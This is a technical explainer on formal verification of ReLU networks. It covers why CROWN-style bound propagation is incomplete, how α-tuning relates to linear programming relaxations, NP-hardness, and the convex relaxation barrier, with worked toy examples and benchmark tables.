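# Why CROWN-style neural network verifiers are incomplete, and how linear programming restores completeness

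## What a robustness verifier has to prove

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a specified set. The most studied case is the robustness of image classifiers. A classifier may label a photograph correctly but change its answer after a barely noticeable alteration to the pixels, called an adversarial perturbation. The altered image is an adversarial example. Attack algorithms search for such images, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note that several defences withstood every attack available when they were published but later failed against new ones. A verifier has to prove that no adversarial example exists anywhere in the specified set.

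CROWN, a method from 2018, attempts such proofs quickly by replacing each nonlinear neuron with straight-line bounds. It is the core of the tool α,β-CROWN. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the tool's developers, states that α,β-CROWN won the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records eight teams in that round, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. But CROWN on its own leaves some true properties unproved, and explaining why requires an exact statement of the problem.

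### From class labels to a margin

A ReLU network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes its pre-activation, h, by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

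The verifier checks a region around an input x0 that the network classifies correctly. For a small number ε, this region contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x0 by at most ε. The region is a box, and it is the ball of radius ε in the maximum norm (ℓ∞). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range, independently of the others.

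Suppose the correct class is c and some other class is c'. The claim "no perturbation in the region turns c into c'" means that the score of c never falls below the score of c'. Subtracting the scores gives the margin

f(x) = (score of c) − (score of c'),

and the claim becomes: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region. (A margin of exactly 0 is a tie. Some authors demand f(x) > 0 instead, which changes little.)

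A toy classifier with two inputs and three classes shows the conversion in numbers. Let x0 = (1, 0). Two hidden neurons have the pre-activations h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, and their outputs are g1 = ReLU(h1) and g2 = ReLU(h2). The scores are

- cat: 2g1 + g2
- dog: g1 + g2
- truck: 2g2

At x0 both neurons output 1, so the scores are 3, 2 and 2, and the network answers "cat". The margin of cat over dog is g1, and the margin of cat over truck is 2g1 − g2. Zhou and colleagues write this subtraction as a matrix with rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), applied after the output layer. The output layer is also linear, so the two combine into one layer, giving an ordinary network whose outputs are the margins. A verifier therefore only needs to check, for each rival class, whether the margin f(x) is ≥ 0 throughout the region.

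With ε = 0.2, both pre-activations stay between 0.6 and 1.4, so each ReLU leaves its input unchanged. The margin over dog is then x1 + x2, which is at least 0.6, and the margin over truck is 2(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 3x2, which is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The classifier is therefore robust at this radius. With ε = 0.3, the margin over dog is still at least 0.4, but the margin over truck drops to 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 at the input (0.7, −0.3). This input is an adversarial example, because its scores are 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 and the network classifies it as "truck".

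Researchers usually run the verifier on a whole test set and report the verified accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust.

### What a lower bound settles

The property holds exactly when the minimum of f over the region is at least 0. That minimum was easy to find in the toy example because no ReLU switched between active and inactive within the region. In general, f has many bends and local minima, and finding the exact minimum is computationally hard. Most verifiers therefore start with a lower bound, a number that is easier to compute and provably at or below f(x) for every x in the region.

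If this lower bound is at least 0, it proves the property. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be negative, zero or positive. Disproving the property requires an input x in the region with f(x) < 0, which a lower bound does not provide.

Two networks small enough to work by hand make this plain, each with a single input x between −1 and 1:

- Example A: f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)
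- Example B: f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

The property f(x) ≥ 0 is true in both examples, since f is 0 everywhere in Example A and has a minimum of 0.1 in Example B. Interval arithmetic, the crudest bounding method, bounds each term separately. In Example B the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, which gives f(x) ≥ 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. The same method gives −1 for Example A. Both bounds are correct, but they are too loose to prove the property. If the constant in Example B changes from +0.1 to −0.1, the property becomes false, since f(0) = −0.1, and the interval bound becomes −0.6. A negative bound is therefore possible whether the property is true or false. Evaluating f at x = 0 is enough to disprove the false property, but proving the true one requires a better bound, because no number of tested inputs is enough.

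A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it correctly answers yes or no for every property. An *incomplete* verifier usually means a sound one that may answer "unknown" however long it runs. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists termination as a requirement separate from completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes it in completeness by requiring a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

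Tjeng and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the set of outputs that a network can produce from the region. A complete verifier works with this set itself, while an incomplete one works with a larger, simpler set that contains it and so cannot answer some questions about the true set. For one classifier of handwritten digits and ε = 0.1, their complete verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the rest. They add that a complete verifier also leaves some questions open under a time limit, although it can resolve more of them with a longer limit.

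Soundness is a property of the algorithm as written on paper. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that bugs can make an implementation of a sound method unsound, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a proof about the full-precision network may not hold for the deployed network.

### Stable and unstable neurons

Verification is hard only because the ReLU bends at 0. For each neuron, a verifier computes intermediate bounds l and u on the pre-activation h, so that l ≤ h ≤ u over the region. These bounds determine whether the bend matters for that neuron. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and outputs h. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. In the toy classifier, both neurons are stable at ε = 0.3, but at ε = 0.6 the bounds on h1 are −0.2 and 2.2, so the first neuron is unstable.

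The label "unstable" depends on the bounds that the verifier computes. A neuron whose pre-activation never goes negative still counts as unstable if the computed l is negative. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) proves that checking stability exactly is NP-hard, and uses CROWN's bounds to find stable neurons instead.

Now suppose that someone fixes the state of every unstable neuron, on or off. Such a choice is an activation pattern. Under a fixed pattern each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or by 0, and for a network with one hidden layer the margin becomes

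f(x) = v · D(Wx + b) + d,

where W and b hold the weights and constants of the hidden layer, v and d those of the output, and D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. This is a linear function of x plus a constant. Deeper networks repeat the same step layer by layer, with the same result.

The formula is valid only for inputs that actually produce the pattern. Each "on" adds the condition h ≥ 0, and each "off" adds h ≤ 0. In Example B the pre-activations are x, between −1 and 1, and x − 0.5, between −1.5 and 0.5. Both neurons are unstable, which makes four patterns:

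| First neuron (h = x) | Second neuron (h = x − 0.5) | Inputs with this pattern | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.1 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x + 0.1 |
| on | on | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.6 |
| off | on | none | 0.6 − x |

The first three rows cover the whole interval, and the smallest value in them is 0.1, which proves the property. No input belongs to the fourth row, because x cannot be at most 0 and at least 0.5 at once. In Example A the two neurons have the same pre-activation, so they switch together, and the two mixed patterns occur only at x = 0.

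N unstable neurons can have up to 2^N activation patterns, so twenty can have about a million. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. If all 300 were unstable, the count would have 91 digits.

### Linear programs, integer programs and SMT solvers

For a single pattern, finding the minimum of f is a standard problem. If the box were the only condition, the minimum of a·x + k, where a holds the coefficients and k is a constant, would be a·x0 + k minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the truck margin x1 + 3x2 at ε = 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.2 × (1 + 3) = 0.2, as before. But the on/off conditions cut the box down to a smaller region with flat sides, which *E-Globe* (2026) describes as a polyhedron, and the formula does not account for those cuts. Minimising a linear function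 over such a region is a linear program (LP). LP solvers are mature and reliable, and they return the exact minimum or report that the region is empty, as it is for the fourth row of the table.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This small addition is enough to express a ReLU exactly. Tjeng and colleagues give every unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and tie the neuron's output g to its pre-activation h with four inequalities:

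g ≥ 0,  g ≥ h,  g ≤ u·a,  g ≤ h − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes g ≤ h, which together with g ≥ h forces g = h. When a = 0, the third becomes g ≤ 0, which forces g = 0, and then g ≥ h requires h ≤ 0. A stable neuron needs no such variable, so tighter values of l and u make the problem smaller. The solver looks for the minimum by solving many linear programs along a search tree. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead decide whether a formula that combines "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic conditions has a solution. Here the formula describes a counterexample: x lies in the region, the network's equations hold, and f(x) < 0. If the formula has no solution, the property is true. Writing each ReLU as "either on or off" can force such a solver to check all 2^N cases. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, avoids much of this by extending the simplex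 method, a classic algorithm for linear programs. It stores h and g as a pair of variables, lets them violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs violations step by step, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs do not resolve the violation.

Most complete verifiers today use branch and bound, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) includes modern SMT-based solvers in this group. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole region. If the bound is negative, it splits an unstable neuron, creating one subproblem with the constraint h ≥ 0 and another with h ≤ 0, and then bounds each. A subproblem in which every unstable neuron has been split is a leaf and corresponds to one activation pattern. Traditionally, verifiers compute the bounds with a linear program. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replaced the linear program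 with CROWN-style bound propagation because bound propagation runs well on graphics processors.

CROWN can fail at two points in this scheme. First, one pass over the whole region may return a negative bound for a true property, because straight lines fit an unstable ReLU only loosely. Splitting every neuron removes this looseness, since every neuron is linear in a leaf, but Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds is still incomplete. This second failure occurs because bound propagation cannot fully take the split constraints into account, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*. In the fourth row of the table, for example, CROWN still bounds 0.6 − x over the whole interval from −1 to 1, although no input in that interval produces the pattern.

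## How CROWN computes a bound

CROWN constructs a linear function that lies at or below the margin f everywhere in the region. The minimum of this function over the region is a lower bound on f. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, which is simplest for ReLU networks but also handles activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) developed a very similar method, DeepPoly, from abstract interpretation, a technique for verifying programs.

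### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose the verifier already has intermediate bounds l and u for a pre-activation h. A stable neuron needs no approximation. For an unstable one, CROWN encloses the output g = ReLU(h) between two straight lines:

αh ≤ g ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph rises above the line outside this range, so the line is a valid upper bound only if the ReLU's input stays between l and u.

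The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, and the bound is sound for every α in [0, 1]. If h ≥ 0, then αh ≤ h = ReLU(h) because α ≤ 1. If h < 0, then αh ≤ 0 = ReLU(h) because α ≥ 0. Slopes outside this range fail. For example, a slope of 1.2 gives 0.6 at h = 0.5, where the ReLU outputs 0.5, and a slope of −0.2 gives 0.2 at h = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0. A poor choice of α within the range makes the bound looser but still sound, so a verifier can choose α by a rule of thumb or a rough search.

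Keeping two lower lines, g ≥ 0 and g ≥ h, would describe the neuron more accurately. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's graph between l and u. Singh and colleagues keep only one lower line because the number of constraints could otherwise grow very large from layer to layer.

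### Substituting backwards

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. CROWN replaces each output in this sum with one of its two lines, according to the sign of its weight. For a lower bound on f, an output with a positive weight gets its lower line. An output with a negative weight gets its upper line, since subtracting something larger gives a smaller result. (For an upper bound on f, the choice is reversed.)

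This leaves a linear function of the last hidden layer's pre-activations. Each of those is a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. CROWN inserts these sums, collects the terms, and chooses lines again by the signs of the new coefficients. It continues until only the input x remains. For a network with one hidden layer the result is

f(x) ≥ v · (D(Wx + b) + s) + d.

This resembles the formula for a fixed activation pattern, with W, b, v and d as before. But for unstable neurons, the diagonal of D holds slopes instead of ones and zeros. The slope is α where the weight in v is positive and u/(u − l) where it is negative. The vector s holds the constants of the lines, which are 0 for a lower line and −ul/(u − l) for an upper line.

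The right-hand side reduces to a·x + k for some coefficients a and constant k, regardless of the number of layers. The earlier closed formula for linear functions gives its minimum over the box, so this step needs no solver.

CROWN computes the intermediate bounds with the same procedure, treating each pre-activation as if it were the network's output. It finds a lower and an upper bound for each one, working layer by layer from the input. In the first hidden layer these bounds are exact over a box, because the pre-activations are linear functions of x. For deeper layers, CROWN uses the lines that bound the earlier activations.

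A small network from Singh and colleagues' paper shows the benefit of substituting before bounding. Two inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and the first hidden layer has the pre-activations h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, both between −2 and 2. One neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation h3 = g1 + g2. Interval arithmetic bounds each output by 2 and so gives h3 ≤ 4. The upper lines are g1 ≤ 0.5h1 + 1 and g2 ≤ 0.5h2 + 1, and substituting them gives

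h3 ≤ 0.5(h1 + h2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels, but interval arithmetic misses this because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. The bound of 3 is still above the true maximum of 2.

Every layer needs its own backward pass, so the number of operations grows with the square of the depth. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give a total on the order of m²n³ operations, whereas exact solvers can take exponential time. They reported computing bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

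### Example B, worked in full

In Example B, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, both neurons are unstable because h1 = x has intermediate bounds [−1, 1] and h2 = x − 0.5 has intermediate bounds [−1.5, 0.5].

The first ReLU has weight +1, so it gets its lower line, αx. The second has weight −1 and gets its upper line. With l = −1.5 and u = 0.5 this line has slope 0.5/2 = 0.25, and it equals

0.25(h2 + 1.5) = 0.25(x − 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25x + 0.25.

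Substituting both lines gives

f(x) ≥ αx − (0.25x + 0.25) + 0.1 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.15.

The input region has centre 0 and radius 1, so the minimum is −0.15 − |α − 0.25|. Only the first neuron's α appears, because the lower bound on f does not use the second neuron's lower line. The table lists the minimum for four values of α.

| α | Linear lower bound on f | Where it is smallest | Output bound |
|---|---|---|---|
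| 1 | 0.75x − 0.15 | x = −1 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25x − 0.15 | x = −1 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.15 | everywhere | −0.15 |
| 0 | −0.25x − 0.15 | x = 1 | −0.40 |

The true minimum is 0.1, so all four bounds are correct, but none proves that f(x) ≥ 0. With α = 1, the bound is worse than the −0.4 from interval arithmetic because the lower line falls to −1 at x = −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

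### Choosing α

For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. The area is (1 − α)u²/2 to the right of 0 and αl²/2 to the left. The sum is linear in α, so one of the extreme slopes, 0 or 1, always gives the smallest area.

DeepPoly also picks the slope that leaves the least area between its lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the bounds of DeepPoly and CROWN as numerically identical. However, the published rules differ when u = |l|, where slopes 0 and 1 leave the same area. CROWN takes α = 1, while DeepPoly takes α = 0. The first neuron of Example B has l = −1 and u = 1, so CROWN's rule gives a bound of −0.90 and DeepPoly's gives −0.40. DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding.

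An earlier method, Fast-Lin, used the same slope for the lower line as for the upper one, u/(u − l). In Example B, this gives α = 0.5 and a bound of −0.40, which is better than CROWN's. On real networks, CROWN's rule did better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest radius ε that each method could certify, averaged over 100 images. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs with 1,024 neurons per layer, the average radius was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, 26% larger. The average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

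A small area at one neuron does not guarantee a good bound at the output. In Example B, the best slope for the first neuron is 0.25 because it cancels the slope of the other neuron's upper line. A rule that uses only the first neuron's l and u cannot find this slope.

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced, therefore treats the slopes as variables and searches for the values that give the best output bound. Write L(x, α) for the linear lower bound and U(x, α) for the corresponding linear upper bound, where α now stands for all the slopes together. The method computes

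- lower bound on f: the maximum over α of [the minimum over x of L(x, α)]
- upper bound on f: the minimum over α of [the maximum over x of U(x, α)]

Equation 9 of Xu and colleagues' paper incorrectly takes the minimum over α for the lower bound and the maximum for the upper bound. As written, it would select the loosest valid bounds, which in Example B means −0.90. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound with the correct maximum.

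The search uses projected gradient ascent. It computes how the output bound changes with each slope, moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest end of that range. In Example B, suppose α starts at 1. The linear bound is smallest at x = −1, where its derivative with respect to α is −1, so the algorithm decreases α. With a step of 0.25, α goes to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the bound improves from −0.90 to −0.65, −0.40 and −0.15.

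Each gradient step requires another full backward pass. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with zero steps and slopes of 0 or 1. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the whole region and 10 for each subproblem in branch and bound. Gradient steps may not reach the best α, but every α in the range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound it has found.

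### The linear program behind the bound

Tuning α cannot raise the bound in Example B above −0.15, and a linear program explains this number. Replace each ReLU with its triangle relaxation and minimise g1 − g2 + 0.1 subject to

- g1 ≥ 0,  g1 ≥ x,  g1 ≤ 0.5(x + 1)
- g2 ≥ 0,  g2 ≥ x − 0.5,  g2 ≤ 0.25(x + 1)
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

For any x, the objective is smallest when g1 takes its lowest permitted value, max(0, x), and g2 takes its highest, 0.25(x + 1). The objective is then max(0, x) − 0.25x − 0.15, which decreases until x = 0 and increases afterwards. Its minimum is therefore −0.15, the same as the bound with the best α.

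At this solution, g1 = 0 and g2 = 0.25. The second neuron in the real network outputs 0 when x = 0, so the triangle contains a point that the network cannot produce. The difference of 0.25 accounts for the whole gap between −0.15 and the true minimum of 0.1.

For a fixed x, the largest value of αx with α in [0, 1] is max(0, x), since a slope of 1 is best for positive x and a slope of 0 for negative x. The LP therefore amounts to choosing the best α separately for each x, whereas α-CROWN fixes one α first and then takes the worst x. Fixing α first can give a weaker bound in general, but the two methods agree here because (α − 0.25)x − 0.15 is linear in α and linear in x, and both variables range over closed intervals. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum.

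The same relation holds in deeper networks. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem whose feasible solutions give lower bounds on the first. Salman and colleagues proved that the relaxed verification problem and its dual have the same optimum, and showed that CROWN corresponds to a dual solution that is quick to compute but generally suboptimal. The slopes α act as dual variables. Xu and colleagues conclude that, with the same fixed intermediate bounds, the best α gives the same output bound as the linear program, but that this equality no longer holds once branch and bound imposes split constraints.

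Chiu and colleagues separate two possible causes of looseness. A verifier may replace the set of possible pre-activations with a larger set, and it may then use linear bounds that are too weak over that larger set. They show that, for a single layer, α-CROWN with the best α has no looseness of the second kind over the box formed by the intermediate bounds. The looseness comes from the box, which includes impossible combinations of pre-activations. In Example B, it contains the pair h1 = −1 and h2 = 0.5, although h2 is always h1 − 0.5. The exact minimum of ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2) + 0.1 over this box is −0.40. CROWN recovers part of the dependence between h1 and h2 by substituting h1 = x and h2 = x − 0.5 before minimising, which raises the bound to −0.15. The bound is still loose because CROWN chooses each line for one neuron on its own, a limit that all relaxations of this kind share.

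### Tuning the intermediate bounds as well

An LP solver must treat l and u as fixed numbers, because the upper line u(h − l)/(u − l) would not be linear if they were variables. α-CROWN can improve l and u as well. In a deep network they come from backward passes, each with its own slopes, and α-CROWN can tune those slopes by gradient steps too. This makes no difference in Example B, because the intermediate bounds for its only hidden layer are exact from the start.

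In a version of Singh and colleagues' network with a different output, the lower bound that CROWN computes for the second-layer pre-activation h3 = g1 + g2 depends on α. h3 is never negative, because it is the sum of two ReLU outputs. With α = 1 for both first-layer neurons, as CROWN's rule prescribes here, the bound is h3 ≥ h1 + h2 = 2x1 ≥ −2. Setting α = 0 for both neurons instead gives h3 ≥ 0. The upper bound is 3 in both cases.

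Now let the margin be

f = h3 − ReLU(h3) + 0.1.

(A ReLU network can pass h3 forward unchanged as ReLU(h3 + 2) − 2, since h3 + 2 stays at or above 0 even under the looser bound.) The margin is exactly 0.1 for every input. With l = −2 and u = 3, however, the neuron counts as unstable, and its upper line is 0.6(h3 + 2). The margin's lower bound becomes

h3 − 0.6(h3 + 2) + 0.1 = 0.4h3 − 1.1.

The LP uses fixed intermediate bounds. Its other constraints force h3 ≥ 0, so its optimum is −1.1, which does not prove the property. α-CROWN can reduce the first-layer slopes to 0 when it computes l, which raises l from −2 to 0. The neuron is then stable, so ReLU(h3) equals h3 and the output bound is 0.1, which proves the property.

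Xu and colleagues observed the same effect in an experiment. An LP built from untuned intermediate bounds gave a much tighter bound than untuned CROWN. As they tuned α over 200 steps, the CROWN bound quickly became tighter than the LP bound. A new LP built from the tuned intermediate bounds was slightly tighter again. So α-CROWN gives a tighter bound than an LP only when the LP has worse intermediate bounds, but according to Xu and colleagues, most complete verifiers at the time built their LPs from untuned bounds or cruder ones.

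### Why the method suits graphics processors

A backward pass consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, plus a choice between two lines for each neuron. Running and training neural networks requires the same kind of arithmetic, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform on many numbers at once. The verifier can therefore bound all the neurons in a layer together and process many branch-and-bound subproblems in one batch. LP solvers are hard to run in parallel this way.

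*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* presents GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on GPUs with the same precision. GPUPoly is written in CUDA C++, a low-level language for GPUs, and Xu and colleagues point out that this makes the gradients for tuning α difficult to obtain. They built their own method on software that computes derivatives automatically. The current α,β-CROWN keeps this design. Its entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a bound-propagation library written with CUDA and PyTorch, a standard framework for training neural networks. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool, one GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

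Parallel hardware alone was not enough. Xu and colleagues measured how much tuning and batching contributed on an image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, using the easiest of their three problem sets. All four verifiers in the table use branch and bound.

| How the verifier bounds subproblems | Average time per property |
|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 seconds |
| Untuned CROWN-style bounds, in GPU batches | 587 seconds |
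| Tuned α, one split at a time | 94 seconds |
| Tuned α, in GPU batches | 12 seconds |

The untuned bounds were quick to compute but so loose that the verifier had no advantage over linear programming (LP). Tuning made each bound slower to compute but cut the total time by more than 80%, because tighter bounds settle subproblems earlier. Xu and colleagues found their verifier significantly faster than the LP-based one even on a single processor core without a GPU.

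## Why no single linear relaxation certifies every true property

CROWN fails to certify some true properties because its lines fit each unstable neuron only loosely. Better lines reduce these failures, but no fast verifier can eliminate them all unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Results about convex sets show that broad classes of relaxations cannot eliminate them either, even with unlimited computing time.

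### Exact verification is NP-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes/no problems such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which polynomial-time algorithms can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

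The classic NP-hard problem is Boolean satisfiability. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can encode this question. Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and add up these terms:

- for each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1
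- for each clause, a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause above, this is ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3).

Let p(x) be the sum. At a satisfying assignment, p is 0. If no satisfying assignment exists, p is at least 1 everywhere. To prove this, let S be the total distance the inputs move when each is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. The terms for the variables add up to S at x. The rounded assignment violates some clause, whose ReLU outputs 1 there, and moving back to x lowers that output by at most S. So p(x) ≥ S + (1 − S) = 1. The property p(x) − 0.5 ≥ 0 therefore holds for every input exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment, so a complete verifier that ran in polynomial time would decide satisfiability in polynomial time.

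Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a hardness proof along with Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed negative value or one fixed positive value. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for one hidden layer and one output on every input region that contains an open set, which includes every box of positive width, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer and not from an unusual choice of region. If all neurons instead pass their input on unchanged, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes.

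CROWN is sound and runs in polynomial time. If it also certified every true property, a single run would decide whether any given property holds, because a failure to certify would mean that the property is false. CROWN therefore fails to certify some true properties unless P = NP. The same holds for α-CROWN with a fixed number of gradient steps and for the LP built from triangle relaxations, which can be solved in polynomial time. The argument does not apply to branch and bound, which may examine exponentially many subproblems.

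This worst-case argument implies that difficult networks exist, but not that trained networks are among them. It also does not estimate how many properties a verifier will miss or by how much. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, identifies the number of ReLU neurons as the source of the hardness. A large network with only twelve unstable neurons has at most 4,096 activation patterns, which a computer can check one by one. Hardness also does not explain why relaxations fail on tiny networks such as Example A, which has two neurons.

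### Example A and the lost link between neurons

In Example A, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x between −1 and 1. Both neurons have the pre-activation x, with exact intermediate bounds l = −1 and u = 1. The triangle relaxation gives each output g the constraints

g ≥ 0,  g ≥ x,  g ≤ 0.5(x + 1).

The LP minimises g1 − g2. For a fixed x, the smallest value is max(0, x) − 0.5(x + 1), which reaches its minimum of −0.5 at x = 0, where g1 = 0 and g2 = 0.5. The relaxation allows each value for its own neuron, but the network can never produce both at once, because its two outputs are always equal.

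At x = 0, the relaxation allows every pair (g1, g2) in a square with sides of length 0.5, while the network produces only the corner (0, 0). No choice of lines removes the rest of the square, since each triangle is already the smallest convex region around its own neuron's graph. Better intermediate bounds cannot help, because the intermediate bounds are already exact. CROWN's lower bound is (α − 0.5)x − 0.5. Its minimum over the input range is −0.5 at best, when α = 0.5. With the standard choices α = 0 and α = 1, the minimum is −1, no better than interval arithmetic. Multiplying both output weights by 100 would leave the function at 0 but lower the best relaxed bound to −50.

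*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this same network to illustrate the difference between relaxations. A relaxation that treats both neurons together includes the equation g1 = g2, and the bound becomes exactly 0.

A programmer could delete the duplicate neuron, but neurons in trained networks usually depend on each other in less obvious ways, as the two neurons in Example B do.

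### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues asked how much of the shortfall on real classifiers comes from this cause. They first placed the existing methods in one framework, where each method replaces the equation for each neuron's activation function, separately, with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. The framework covers CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and several methods that start from dual problems. For ReLU networks, the triangle LP is the tightest of these methods, provided that the intermediate bounds also come from LPs.

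Taking the dual of the original, non-convex verification problem, without relaxing it first, might have avoided this limit. But Salman and colleagues proved that this dual has the same optimum as the tightest relaxation, and they called the shared limit a convex relaxation barrier.

"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" (Salman et al., 2019) measured the barrier by solving the tightest relaxation exactly. For each image, separate LPs computed the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one more LP was solved for each incorrect class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The networks were small by current standards. They included fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons or two of 100, and several convolutional networks. Some were trained normally, some on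 adversarial examples, and some to improve a relaxed bound directly.

The table covers three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Salman and colleagues report error rates, which are converted here to verified accuracies. The quick method is a dual algorithm by Wong and Kolter that needs no LP solver. The MILP solver had a time limit of one hour. The last column is the share of images that the network classified correctly both before and after an attack, which is an upper limit on the verified accuracy of any sound verifier.

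| Training and ε | Quick method | Tightest relaxation | MILP | Withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Adversarial examples, 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| Relaxed bound, 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

Solving the relaxation exactly certified about 9 or 10 percentage points more images in the first two rows. It still failed to certify at least 13% of the test images in the first row and 27% in the second, even though the MILP solver proved those images robust. These failures are entirely due to the relaxation, whereas part of the remaining gap to the attack may come from the MILP solver's time limit or from weaknesses in the attack. In the third row, the relaxation missed only about 3%, so the barrier matters much less for a network trained with such bounds in mind.

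Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify, using ten images from each of two datasets. On handwritten digits, the smallest radius at which attacks succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained on a relaxed bound. On small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks. The sample is small, but the pattern agrees with the larger experiment.

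### Three ways past the barrier

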